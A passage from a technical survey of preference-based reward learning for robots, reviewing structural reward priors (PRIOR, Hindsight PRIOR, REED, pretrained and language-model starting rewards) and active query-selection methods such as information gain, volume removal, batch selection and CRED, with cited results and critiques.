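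Looking at one clip at a time can be misleading. A person may prefer a dull clip only because the robot fell over in the other one, in which case nothing in the dull clip deserves extra reward. The *proxy-labelling prior* therefore uses a network that receives both clips and predicts the person's answer. The program measures how strongly each step influences the prediction, makes positive values in the rejected clip negative, and pulls the rewards towards the resulting pattern.

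Both networks can take as input a *symbolic state*, a list of true-or-false statements in terms a person would use. The assumption is that people reason about behaviour in these terms. Someone has to supply the translation from raw observations to symbols.

Verma and Metcalf tested PRIOR on an 8×8 grid, where the agent starts in the top left corner and should reach the bottom right. Each of the eight symbols indicated whether the agent was at a particular edge or corner. A scripted teacher that never erred preferred the clip with the lower average distance to the goal. PRIOR needed 40 queries to learn a reward that was negative everywhere, fell with distance from the goal and led the agent there, compared with 96 for PEBBLE.

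This is a very small test. Its forty queries each compare two eight-step clips, for a total of 640 steps, or an average of ten per grid cell. Verma and Metcalf call the study preliminary and do not report how much results vary across repeated runs. Neither method worked with clips of three or five steps.

The reason for PRIOR's advantage is also unclear. With 40 queries, PEBBLE correctly gave lower rewards to cells further from the goal, but made all of them positive. The clips were equally long, so the answers contained no information about the sign of the rewards. PRIOR's two extra terms didn't provide it either, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the softmax shares unchanged. Its negative rewards must come from something else, perhaps the limit of −1 to 1 on the network's output. When Verma and Metcalf forced both methods to produce rewards between −1 and 0, both found the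 best policy, so a simple assumption about the sign was enough to fix PEBBLE's behaviour. PRIOR's reward was still closer to the true one, with a distance of 0.54 against 0.82.

### Hindsight PRIOR

The same researchers kept the attention weights but dropped the proxy labels and the symbols in a later method, Hindsight PRIOR. In *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) train a *world model*, a transformer that predicts the next state from the states and actions so far. It learns from everything the agent does, so it needs no labels. After a clip ends, the program feeds the clip through the world model and averages the attention weights over the network's layers.

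The program then divides the clip's predicted return among its steps in proportion to these weights. Suppose the weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the reward model currently predicts (2, 2, 1), a return of 5. The targets are 0.5, 1.0 and 3.5. The extra loss is the average squared difference between predictions and targets, here $(1.5^2+1^2+2.5^2)/3 = 3.17$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat G\big)^2,$$

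where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, $\alpha_t$ its attention weight and $\hat G$ the predicted return. The targets add up to 5, so the comparisons still determine how good the clip is and the weights determine where the reward goes.

The weights measure only importance, so all targets in a clip have the same sign as the predicted return. If the predicted return were −5, the targets would be −0.5, −1.0 and −3.5, with the most negative target going to the most important step. Giving every step the same sign is wrong for a clip containing one good moment and one bad one. The same state can also have a large weight in one clip and a small weight in another, but the reward model has to give it a single reward, so the loss can only pull that reward towards a compromise.

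On nine simulated robot tasks with a scripted teacher, Hindsight PRIOR did better on average than PEBBLE and three of its successors. Verma and Metcalf then replaced parts of the method to find out what helped:

- Dividing the return equally among the steps was about as good as PEBBLE, or slightly better. Merely spreading reward more smoothly therefore explains little of the gain.
- Training the reward model to reflect how the environment changes, without dividing up the return, also improved only slightly on PEBBLE. This version used a *bisimulation* loss, which gives two states similar internal representations if their rewards and likely next states are similar.
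- Rescaling the weights so that the most important step always had 2.7 times the weight of the least important one worked about as well as the original weights. Their exact size may matter less than their order.
- Making $\lambda$ so large that only the prior counted left the agent unable to learn anything. A reward of zero at every step satisfies this loss perfectly, since the return and all the targets are then zero too.

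Choosing $\lambda$ takes some tuning. Verma and Metcalf used 1,000 for the arm tasks and 5 for walking and running. The right value for a real person's unknown reward is harder to find.

### Do people judge by the states that predict the future?

Hindsight PRIOR assumes that the states a world model needs for its predictions also determine a person's answer. Verma and Metcalf cite psychological research showing that people attend selectively when they evaluate behaviour. They also inspected the world model's weights in Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game, and found that it attended to the point where the character jumps towards a rope. They saw a similar overlap with critical moments in the arm tasks. But they did not measure where people look or ask which moments people found decisive, and they acknowledge that different people may care about different states.

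Their main experiments could not test the assumption either, because the scripted teacher adds up the true rewards of all steps without giving any step extra weight. Since equal weights barely helped, the attention weights probably contained some information about where the true reward was high in these tasks. That is useful, but it isn't evidence about what people pay attention to.

The assumption can fail. For example, a robot arm carrying a full cup may spill a little coffee. The spill hardly affects where the arm goes next, so a world model can ignore it, but the person may well base their answer on it. Xing's proof about attention suggests that comparisons alone may not reveal such a mistake.

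Gao and colleagues take the weights from a demonstration of the task instead. For each step of a labelled clip, their program finds the most similar step in the demonstration, and the closer the match, the larger the weight. They then replace the return in the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum, $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$, rather than adding a second loss. With weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, an answer has seven times as much effect on the third reward as on the first.

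They compared this with Hindsight PRIOR's extra loss, using the same weights from the demonstration in both. These are the success rates with 200 scripted labels, averaged over five runs:

| Task | No weights | Weights in an extra loss | Weights in the Bradley-Terry formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 23% | 37% | 75% |
| Pull a handle | 27% | 33% | 59% |
| Turn a dial | 44% | 38% | 48% |

Gao and colleagues think the extra loss conflicts with the comparisons. With 100 labels, the loss was no better than using no weights. They did not try the world model's attention weights in their own formula, so it is unknown whether Hindsight PRIOR would improve in the same way.

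They also collected 200 answers from experienced human annotators on each of two tasks. Their method succeeded 56% of the time at closing a box and 70% at sweeping an object into a hole, while two other methods reached at most 19% and 40%. This is encouraging, but the test with human answers did not include the standard model without weights, so it does not show how much the weighting contributed.

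### Rewards that reflect the consequences of actions

Another structural prior assumes only that actions with similar consequences should earn similar rewards. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) builds this assumption into a method called REED. Its reward model first summarises the state and action as a list of numbers, and a single linear layer turns that summary into a reward. A separate branch of the network uses the same numbers to predict the summary of the next state. This prediction task needs no human labels, so REED can train the summary on every step the agent has taken. Only the linear layer depends entirely on human labels.

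REED comes in two versions. In the *distillation* version, the predicted summary has to point in the same direction as the real one. In the *contrastive* version, it has to be closer to the real next state than to other states in the batch. Metcalf and colleagues tested both on simulated walking and running with a scripted teacher. The figures give performance as a fraction of what an agent achieves with the true reward, averaged over training:

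| Task | PEBBLE, 500 labels | PEBBLE, 50 labels | REED distillation, 50 labels | REED contrastive, 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Four-legged walker | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Running cheetah | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the study, summarises this as the same performance with a tenth of the labels. That is true of the four-legged walker but slightly overstates the result for the other two. The paper's table lists 0.31 for contrastive REED on the four-legged walker and 0.83 for a rival method, but the abstract gives 83% for REED, so the two table entries were probably swapped.

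In the 2023 paper, the researchers checked whether any additional task would help a reward model with few labels. As a control, they replaced next-state prediction with a task based on altered images. For a walker that learned from images with 50 labels, this raised performance only from 5.5% to 5.6%. With 1,000 labels the image task helped a lot, but REED was better at every number of labels. Predicting next states therefore seems to matter most when labels are scarce.

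REED helped less with the robot arm, where consecutive states look very similar. The distillation version often collapsed because the network gave every state the same summary, which makes the next summary trivial to predict but gives the reward layer no information about the state. The contrastive version avoids this because the network must distinguish the real next state from others, which it can't do if their summaries are identical. With 2,500 labels, the contrastive version raised performance from 0.37 to 0.49 at pressing a button and from 0.15 to 0.21 at sweeping. Metcalf and colleagues warn that the network can also overfit when the agent learns slowly and fills its records with near-identical steps.

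These gains are much larger than the slight improvement Verma and Metcalf got from their dynamics-aware bisimulation loss. That loss depends on predicted rewards, which are unreliable early in training, whereas REED's prediction task does not use rewards. This may explain part of the difference, although the two studies also used different numbers of labels.

### The reward model before the first answer

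An untrained reward network assigns arbitrary rewards. Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, mapped these starting rewards on grids and found them "patchy", with peaks in random places. The agent did much better when the random seed happened to put high rewards near the goal. An agent that heads for an accidental peak also tends to produce similar clips, which make for poor first queries.

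Their remedy is to train the reward model before the first query to predict the same number, such as 0.4, for every state the agent has visited. This needs no human answers and very little computation. On a 7×7 grid, it gave better results than four common ways of setting the initial weights, and its results varied less between runs than with three of them. The fourth, setting all weights to zero, gave steady but poor results. The method also did better on a 15×15 grid. The averages come from only three runs. The researchers left robot tasks for later work, and it is uncertain whether the benefit would carry over to them, because others regard random starting rewards as useful for making the agent explore.

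Where related tasks exist, the reward model can start with much more than a constant. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, train it on comparisons from ten earlier arm tasks, using an algorithm called *model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML). The algorithm does not look for weights that work well on all ten tasks at once. It looks for starting weights $\psi$ from which a small correction is enough:

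$$\min_\psi \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(\psi - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\psi, D_i),\, D_i\big).$$

Here $D_i$ holds the comparisons for task $i$, and the bracketed expression is the result of one gradient descent step of size $\alpha$ on that task. A model that has learned about opening windows and drawers may need only a few answers about doors. Whenever new answers arrive, the program returns to the pretrained weights and adapts them again to all the answers so far. Starting from the same weights but continuing with ordinary training worked less well.

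On six new tasks with a scripted teacher, the method generally matched PEBBLE with a twentieth of the labels, and it fell short of an agent trained on the true reward only on button pressing. The method saves labels only on new tasks, because the ten old ones still need comparisons, which the scripted teacher generated here from known rewards.

With so few queries, Hejna and Sadigh could have real people answer them. In the window-closing task, the pretrained agent learned from their answers, while PEBBLE failed completely. People also found the pretrained agent's clips easier to compare, because it soon began to handle objects. The prior helped less with closing a door, where PEBBLE made real progress. A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, but the pretrained reward favoured grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh also expect learning from scratch to work better for a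 task very unlike the pretraining tasks.

### Starting rewards from pretrained models

A language model can supply a starting reward without any earlier robot tasks. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-5 a description of the task and of the robot's state, had it write five reward functions as program code, and kept the one that ran best. They also tried simple formulas written by hand and rewards learned from demonstrations. In each case the starting reward $r_0$ stays fixed and the comparisons train a correction:

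$$r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r_0(s,a)).$$

The algorithm does not use the squared penalty from the derivation. Instead, it scales $r_0$ to a standard deviation of 1 and limits the correction to between −1 and 1.

The GPT-5 rewards gave the fastest learning on the arm tasks when the program worked from exact positions. On walking tasks, agents learned more slowly with them than with a simple hand-written rule, such as one that rewards an upright torso. Agents trained on a starting reward alone, without comparisons, succeeded at most 60% of the time on two arm tasks, but reached 100% with the correction. The method also needed fewer answers than PEBBLE. When the researchers cut each batch of queries from 50 to 5, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while agents with a GPT-5 or hand-written starting reward stayed at 85% or more.

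Cao and colleagues also reversed a hand-written reward to favour the wrong behaviour, and the agent still reached 100% success. The correction takes $r_0$ as an input, so it can learn that low values are good. This result is reassuring about bad priors, but it also makes a high final success rate weak evidence that the prior was right. With a good prior, the agent should learn faster and from fewer answers.

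In a test with five volunteers and 400 answers, a hand-written prior again beat PEBBLE. However, the volunteers saw each clip's total reward displayed above it as a "soft reference", which may have influenced their answers.

A *vision-language model*, which relates images to text, can also answer comparisons in place of a person. *VLP* (2025) trains such a model on videos with instructions so that it can label clips for tasks it has not encountered. *PRIMT* (2025) combines answers from pretrained models with artificially modified clips and an additional loss designed for credit assignment, which means finding the steps that caused success. Its learned rewards followed progress through a task more closely than those of RL-VLM-F, an earlier method whose step rewards were noisy or erratic even where it ranked whole clips correctly. Replacing the person with a model therefore does not solve credit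 assignment by itself.

Wrong labels from such a model can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) limits this risk by using the labels to learn a *potential* $\Phi$, a score for how promising each state is. In potential-based shaping, the agent receives an existing task reward plus $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an episode, these additions cancel except for the values at the start and end, so in theory even a bad potential leaves the best policy unchanged and only slows learning. However, the method requires an existing task reward, which preference learning is usually meant to replace.

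*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) still uses human labels for difficult cases. A vision-language model scores each frame by how well it matches a description such as "open the door", and the clip with the higher total is labelled as preferred. The program then compares this label with the reward model's prediction. It keeps the label if the two roughly agree and reverses it if they disagree very strongly. A person labels a sample of the cases in between, and these human labels also train two small layers added to the vision-language model.

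On five robot-arm tasks, the method did as well with 1,000 human answers as PEBBLE did with 2,000. After training on a related task, such as closing a window before opening one, 500 were enough, not counting those for the first task. The method failed without human answers, even when the program filtered out suspicious labels, because the reward model had learned from the same bad labels it was supposed to check. It also did worse when people were shown randomly chosen pairs instead of the uncertain ones.

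## Which comparison should the human be asked to make next?

Priors reduce the number of answers a reward model needs, and well-chosen questions can reduce it further. *Active learning* means choosing each query based on the answers so far. A program scores every candidate pair of clips with an acquisition function and shows the person the pair with the highest score.

### The ideal score and its cost

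An answer is useful if it improves what the agent does. The natural score is therefore the *expected value of information*, the amount by which the agent's expected return rises once it knows the answer. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) defines it as the expected change in the value of the agent's current state. For an agent that chooses among policies $\pi$, the value of a query is

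$$\text{EVOI} = \sum_{a\in\{A,B\}} P(a)\,\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R(\pi)\mid a] \;-\; \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R(\pi)].$$

In the earlier example of speed and smoothness, one comparison left the agent expecting a return of 2.0 from the fast behaviour and 1.5 from the balanced one. Suppose the program repeats that comparison. If the person picks A again, the agent still chooses the fast behaviour. The probability that they pick B is 0.30. In that case, the expected return of the fast behaviour falls to 1.24, so the agent switches to the balanced one and gains 0.26. Repeating the comparison therefore raises the expected return by 0.30 × 0.26, or about 0.08.

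A question is useless if its answer could not change the agent's choice, however uncertain the weights are. For example, *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which studies agents whose return is reduced each time they observe a reward, points out that learning a state's reward cannot help the agent choose if it will pass through that state whatever it does.

The example has only two behaviours, but a robot has to find its best behaviour by training, and the formula requires a training run for each of the two possible answers to every candidate query. A pool of 1,000 clips contains 499,500 pairs, so choosing a single question would take almost a million training runs. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) rejects a related rule, which looks for the answer that would change the policy most, because it is "prohibitively expensive" when there are many queries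 to choose from.

Planning several questions ahead is even harder. A question can be worth asking because its answer helps determine the next question, but finding the best sequence is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in reasonable time on large problems. In practice, programs choose one question at a time, scoring each candidate by what its answer would reveal about the reward rather than by its effect on behaviour.

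### Four cheaper scores

All the usual scores start from a sample of $M$ plausible reward functions, drawn from a posterior or supplied by an ensemble. For a given pair of clips, let $p_i$ be the Bradley-Terry probability that a person with the $i$-th reward function picks A, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these probabilities. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$, in bits, is its entropy:

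$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

*Predictive entropy* is $h(\bar p)$. It is largest, at 1 bit, when the program has no idea which clip the person will pick.

*Ensemble disagreement* is the variance of the predictions,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

Christiano and colleagues used a score of this kind, and PEBBLE can use either disagreement or predictive entropy, as *CRED* notes.

*Volume removal* comes from Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They pictured the possible reward weights as a region of space from which each answer cuts away a part. With noisy answers, the cut is gradual. The program multiplies each weight vector's probability by the probability of the answer, as in Bayes' rule, but does not rescale the result to add up to 1. If the person picks A, the total shrinks from 1 to $\bar p$, so the answer has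 removed $1-\bar p$. If they pick B, it has removed $\bar p$. The expected volume removed is

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)+(1-\bar p)\,\bar p = 2\bar p(1-\bar p).$$

*Information gain* is the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior over rewards. Computed directly, it would need a new posterior for every possible answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, used an equivalent form that needs only the current sample:

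$$h(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_i h(p_i).$$

The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that the person's own hesitation would leave even if the program knew their reward function exactly. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the uncertainty that an answer can resolve.

The scores differ most on pairs that look equally uncertain. Suppose that for one query, half the candidate rewards give A a probability of 0.95 and half give it 0.05, while for another, all of them give it 0.5. The average is 0.5 in both cases, which has an entropy of 1 bit. A probability of 0.95 or 0.05 has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the information gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits for the first query and 1 − 1 = 0 for the second. The table adds two more queries.

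| Probability of A under the candidate rewards | Predictive entropy | Volume removed | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 0.95, half 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| All 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Half 0.7, half 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Predictive entropy and volume removal depend only on $\bar p$ and both peak at 0.5, so they always rank pairs of clips in the same order. Both rank the useless second query above the last one. Disagreement is correctly zero for the useless query, but it is the same for the last two queries because the predictions are 0.4 apart in both. The last query provides almost twice as much information as the one before it, because if the person picks B, the candidates that gave A a 99% chance become very unlikely.

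Information gain doesn't account for how the agent will use the reward. Learning a weight counts fully towards the score even if that weight never affects behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) cites evidence that scores of this kind can be suboptimal. Other researchers have proposed scores for identifying the best behaviour, including one based on *regret*, the return an agent loses by acting on the wrong reward.

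### Questions that people cannot answer

A pair of identical clips gives $p_i = 0.5$ under every reward function, so it has the highest possible volume removal score even though the answer provides no information about the reward function. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, for queries with any number $K$ of clips, this score cannot exceed $1-1/K$, and that $K$ copies of the same clip reach that limit. The same query has the lowest possible information gain.

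Volume removal had nevertheless worked in earlier experiments. The researchers think this is because the search for the best pair usually stopped at a local maximum of the score, where the two clips were different. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* also tried volume removal and found it often got stuck.

Near-identical clips cause the same problem. In their 2021 journal paper, Bıyık and colleagues describe a self-driving car that has to learn how fast its owner likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. Asking whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph would rule out half the range if the owner never erred, but a real owner could not tell the two speeds apart.

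A choice between 24.9 and 25.1 mph splits the range at the same point as a choice between 22.5 and 27.5 mph, and volume removal gives both questions the top score. Information gain is much higher for the second. If each mile per hour away from the owner's preferred speed lowers the return by one point, the returns for 24.9 and 25.1 mph differ by at most 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the owner then picks the better speed at most 55% of the time, so the answer provides about 0.007 bits. The answer to the second question provides about 0.74 bits, because most owners would have a clear favourite.

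This advantage depends on the program's model of the person. If the program assumed that owners were ten times as sensitive to speed, it would calculate that the question about 24.9 and 25.1 mph provides 0.47 bits of information. The 2019 paper acknowledges that the approach is only as accurate as its model of human choice, and describes an extension that learns the person's sensitivity along with the reward.

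### Experiments with simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on four tasks: an abstract control problem, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching past an obstacle. For each task they drew 100 random reward functions and had a scripted teacher answer with Bradley-Terry noise. The program chose from 500,000 random pairs and learned a linear reward. They measured success by the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. The program learned faster with information gain on all four tasks.

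The scripted teacher also made fewer mistakes on these questions, especially early on. This fits the theory, since the candidate rewards differ widely at the start and many pairs separate them clearly. Later, the remaining candidates are more alike, and even the best question is hard to answer. But questions chosen by information gain were only slightly easier for the teacher than random ones. Much of the difference in difficulty between information gain and volume removal arose because volume removal picked unusually hard questions.

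In the tests with real people, 15 participants did the driving and tossing tasks and 12 worked with a physical Fetch arm. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, 15 chosen by each score, in random order and without knowing which score had chosen each question.

- After every question, participants rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose. Questions from information gain were significantly easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005).
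- They also said whether they could see any difference between the clips. Volume removal produced significantly more indistinguishable pairs in driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005), but not clearly so with the arm.
- At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, participants watched the best behaviour under each learned reward. They preferred the one learned through information gain (p < 0.05).

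The last result matters most, because a person could find questions easy without teaching the robot much. But the participants compared information gain only with volume removal, whose questions are hard to answer. Beating volume removal does not show that information gain also beats random questions with real people, and the evidence on that point is mixed.

The theory behind one-step selection is also weaker than the researchers first thought. In 2019 they offered a proof that choosing questions one at a time by information gain comes close to the best possible sequence. The proof relied on the fact that a given question tells you less, on average, if you ask it after other questions. The 2021 paper withdraws the guarantee because the information gain would have to shrink after every particular set of answers, and it may not. Volume removal does have a guarantee, but only for the amount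 of volume removed, which a comparison of two identical clips also maximises.

### When to stop

Information gain can also be used to decide when to stop asking questions. The program gives each question a penalty and stops when no question's score exceeds its penalty. The penalty can reflect the person's time, or be lower for pairs that differ mainly in one feature, which may be easier to interpret. Bıyık and colleagues set the penalty using 100 simulated users and tested it on 100 others. The rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total penalty was highest.

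They argue that stopping is then optimal because later questions will be worth even less on average. This treats the later questions as fixed in advance, so it leaves out the case where the answer to a low-value question would show which good question to ask next.

### Where the candidate pairs come from

A score is useful only if the program has good pairs to apply it to. Sadigh and colleagues' program *synthesised* pairs by searching directly over starting positions and sequences of actions for two trajectories that would remove the most volume. In a driving simulator, it learned the reward faster than programs that chose questions passively or did not synthesise them. But running this search for every question is slow, so the people who trained a robot arm with a demonstration and comparisons had to wait for each one.

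The alternative is to record many clips in advance and score pairs from this *pool*, as Zhou and Biyik do with their Kalman filter. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) applies disagreement and information gain to a fixed dataset, so the agent never has to act during training. The program can keep drawing random pairs until its time runs out, then show the human the pair with the highest score. Choosing from a pool is fast and every clip is physically possible, but the program can only ask about behaviour already in the pool.

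### Several questions at once

Even with a pool, updating the posterior after every answer makes the person wait, and only one person can answer at a time. Choosing, say, ten questions at once solves both problems. But the ten highest-scoring pairs will probably be almost the same question, so after the first answer, the other nine add little. Under a linear reward, only the difference between the two clips' features matters, so two pairs can look quite different on screen and still be duplicates.

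In principle, the program could score whole batches by information gain, but it would have to consider every combination of answers (1,024 for ten questions) for every possible batch. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, instead look for batches whose questions are both informative and unlike each other.

Their simpler methods keep only the highest-scoring questions and then choose a varied batch from them. One groups similar questions into clusters and takes the most central question from each. Another, *successive elimination*, repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the one with the lower score until ten are left. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh), which presents a software library of these methods, reports that successive elimination is often the most efficient of the simple ones.

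Their main method uses a *determinantal point process*, a probability distribution over sets that favours variety. In its standard form, the weight of a set of two questions with scores $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $s$ is the determinant

$$\begin{vmatrix} q_1^2 & q_1q_2s\\ q_1q_2s & q_2^2\end{vmatrix}=q_1^2q_2^2(1-s^2).$$

Two questions with scores of 0.71 and 0.70 and a similarity of 0.99 get a weight of about 0.005. Replacing the second with a question that scores 0.40 but has a similarity of 0.1 to the first raises the weight to 0.08. The program searches for the batch with the highest weight. This method performed best of the batch methods the researchers tried.

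Asking questions in batches still requires more answers than asking them one at a time, because the earlier answers in a batch can't be used to choose the later questions. But batches reduce waiting and computing time, so they may be worthwhile when many people with the same preferences can answer in parallel.

### More than one bit per answer

An "about equal" button raises the most that one answer can provide from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, the logarithm of three possible answers. Bıyık and colleagues model it with a threshold $\delta$, roughly the smallest difference a person can perceive:

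$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-(R_A-R_B)}},\qquad P(\text{equal})=(e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(A)\,P(B).$$

With $\delta=1$, a person presses the "about equal" button 46% of the time when the clips are equally good and 10% of the time when one is ahead by three points. In the simulations, the button reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. Throwing away the "about equal" answers slowed learning on three of the four tasks, so the gain came partly from the information in those answers and not only from avoiding forced guesses. This makes sense, because learning that two clips are equally good rules out every reward function that scores them very differently.

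Offering more options raises the limit further. Picking the best of four clips can provide up to 2 bits and ranking all four up to 4.6, though the person has to watch four clips instead of two. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) uses reward functions as the options instead of clips. The program selects a small set of them by information gain, and a designer picks from that set.

A robot can also use information gain to choose what kind of question to ask. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) presents INQUIRE, a system that treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set. In a comparison, the person chooses between two trajectories. In a demonstration or correction, they choose from all trajectories the robot could follow from its current position, and when they approve or disapprove, they choose between yes and no. INQUIRE computes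 the expected information from each kind of feedback, can account for the effort each takes, and requests the best kind. In four simulated tasks, it learned more accurate rewards than two systems that used one kind of feedback or a fixed pattern. It helped most when the robot had to ask again from a position where it had already received feedback.

Collecting a demonstration before the comparisons also helps, because the program can use it to choose better comparisons, while the demonstration itself is the same whenever the person gives it. Bıyık and colleagues tested this in 2021 with one demonstration and 15 comparisons on four simulated tasks. Starting with the demonstration gave consistently better rewards than adding it afterwards, though the differences were small.

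### CRED: changing the scene as well as the clips

Random movements are a poor source of comparisons for long tasks. A delivery robot that moves at random will rarely produce two sensible routes that differ in an interesting way. The surroundings can be just as limiting. If every street near the robot is paved, no pair of routes will reveal what the customer thinks of driving over grass.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) addresses both problems with a method called CRED. To generate clips, CRED draws reward weights from the posterior and keeps a few that point in very different directions. It trains a policy for each of these as if they were the true weights, and records the resulting trajectory as a clip. It then computes the information gain for every pair of clips. Each clip shows the best behaviour under one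 plausible set of preferences, so comparing two clips tends to mean comparing two plausible sets of preferences.

An outer search changes the environment, for instance by replacing grass with gravel. Testing an environment is expensive because CRED has to train new policies for it. The search therefore uses *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a Gaussian process to the information gains found so far and predicts the gain for untried environments. It next tries the environment with the highest value of

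$$\mu(\theta)+\kappa\,\sigma(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ describes the environment, $\mu$ is the predicted gain, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of the prediction and $\kappa$ sets how much to favour the unknown. The person finally sees the best pair in the best environment.

The first test, GridWorld, used a 15 × 15 map of brick, gravel, sand and grass. The search could not handle all 225 cells as separate variables, so the researchers trained a network to compress each map into a shorter list of numbers. Ten simulated users with different preferences answered the questions. CRED learned rewards from one map and imagined variations of it, and the researchers tested those rewards on three new maps. The second test used street maps, with distance, travel time and changes in height as features. CRED trained on a made-up network of nine junctions and 12 streets, and the researchers tested the rewards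 on real streets from OpenStreetMap within 500 metres of a central point.

The figures below show how much less return an agent earned with the learned reward than with the true one, on the new maps at the end of training.

| Source of the questions | GridWorld | Street maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random trajectories | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Policy for the average reward, with some random actions | 6.32% | 0.62% |
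| The same policy, with designed environments | 4.77% | 3.49% |
| Trajectories for different sampled rewards, fixed environment | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| CRED (both parts) | 0.70% | 0.01% |

In GridWorld, CRED's improvement over every alternative was statistically significant. CRED found the right reward within 15 questions, while random trajectories took about 25 when they succeeded. Neither part of CRED achieved much alone, probably because designed environments are of little use if both clips show similar behaviour, and contrasting preferences can still lead to the same route if the map offers no other.

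The street-map result is much weaker than the headline 97% reduction makes it sound. The fall was from 0.33% to 0.01%, and the paper does not mark it as significant. All the methods learned to reach the destination, which accounts for most of the reward, so there was little room for improvement. Each part of CRED on its own did worse than random trajectories. Tung and colleagues point out that random trajectories have an unfair advantage here, because they do not have to reach the goal and so can vary more.

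The 2026 version of the work, *CRED*, tests whether environments need to be designed or can be random. It uses three simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft in varying wind, carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and delivering food over different kinds of ground. The correlation between CRED's learned reward and the true one reached 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906. Random environments gave worse results, except on the delivery task, where random trajectories in random environments did as well or better.

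The researchers then tested that combination, CRED, and the policy for the average reward with 25 people. With only six questions per task, the median correlations with the true reward were as follows.

| Task | CRED | Random trajectories and environments | Policy for the average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

All of CRED's advantages in this table were significant except the one over random trajectories in the coffee task. Participants also found its questions easier, giving them a median rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for the random ones. So random trajectories did well with simulated users in the delivery task but worse with real users, who had to make sense of routes that might lead nowhere.

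The researchers told participants to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, so that there would be a true reward to compare with the learned one. The study therefore measures how well people could convey a preference they had been given, rather than their own tastes. CRED also needs a simulator in which it can rearrange the world. It requires fewer human answers but considerably more computing, because it trains several policies for every environment it considers.

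## When do carefully chosen queries fail to beat random ones?

CRED's queries beat random ones in most of its tests, but it learned linear rewards over a few features. With neural reward models and agents that are still learning, choosing queries carefully often helps little and sometimes does harm.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that selecting queries by ensemble disagreement gave worse results than random choice on some tasks. Their program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those with the highest disagreement. They compared this rule with random selection, using a scripted teacher that gave 700 answers per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game, with five runs for each robot task and generally three for each game. They called the rule a crude approximation and left better ones to later work.

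Four years later, *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) compared choosing queries at random with choosing them by ensemble disagreement or predictive entropy, again with a scripted teacher and ten runs per rule. Both uncertainty scores beat random choice on a four-legged walker, but neither did on the simpler two-legged walker and running cheetah.

### Poor estimates of uncertainty

Both studies measured disagreement with only three networks. If the predictions for a pair follow a bell curve, a variance computed from three of them has a standard deviation as large as its average. With 100 predictions, the standard deviation would be 14% of the average. A program that keeps the top tenth of pairs by this score will choose some pairs only because the three networks happened to differ on them.

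Zhou and Biyik tested how much query selection helps under five ways of estimating uncertainty. For each, they compared 60 queries chosen by information gain with 60 chosen at random from the same pool of 150,000 pairs. The table shows the difference in how well the models predicted new answers, measured by log-likelihood averaged over training and rescaled.

| Uncertainty estimate | Gain over random queries | p-value |
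|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
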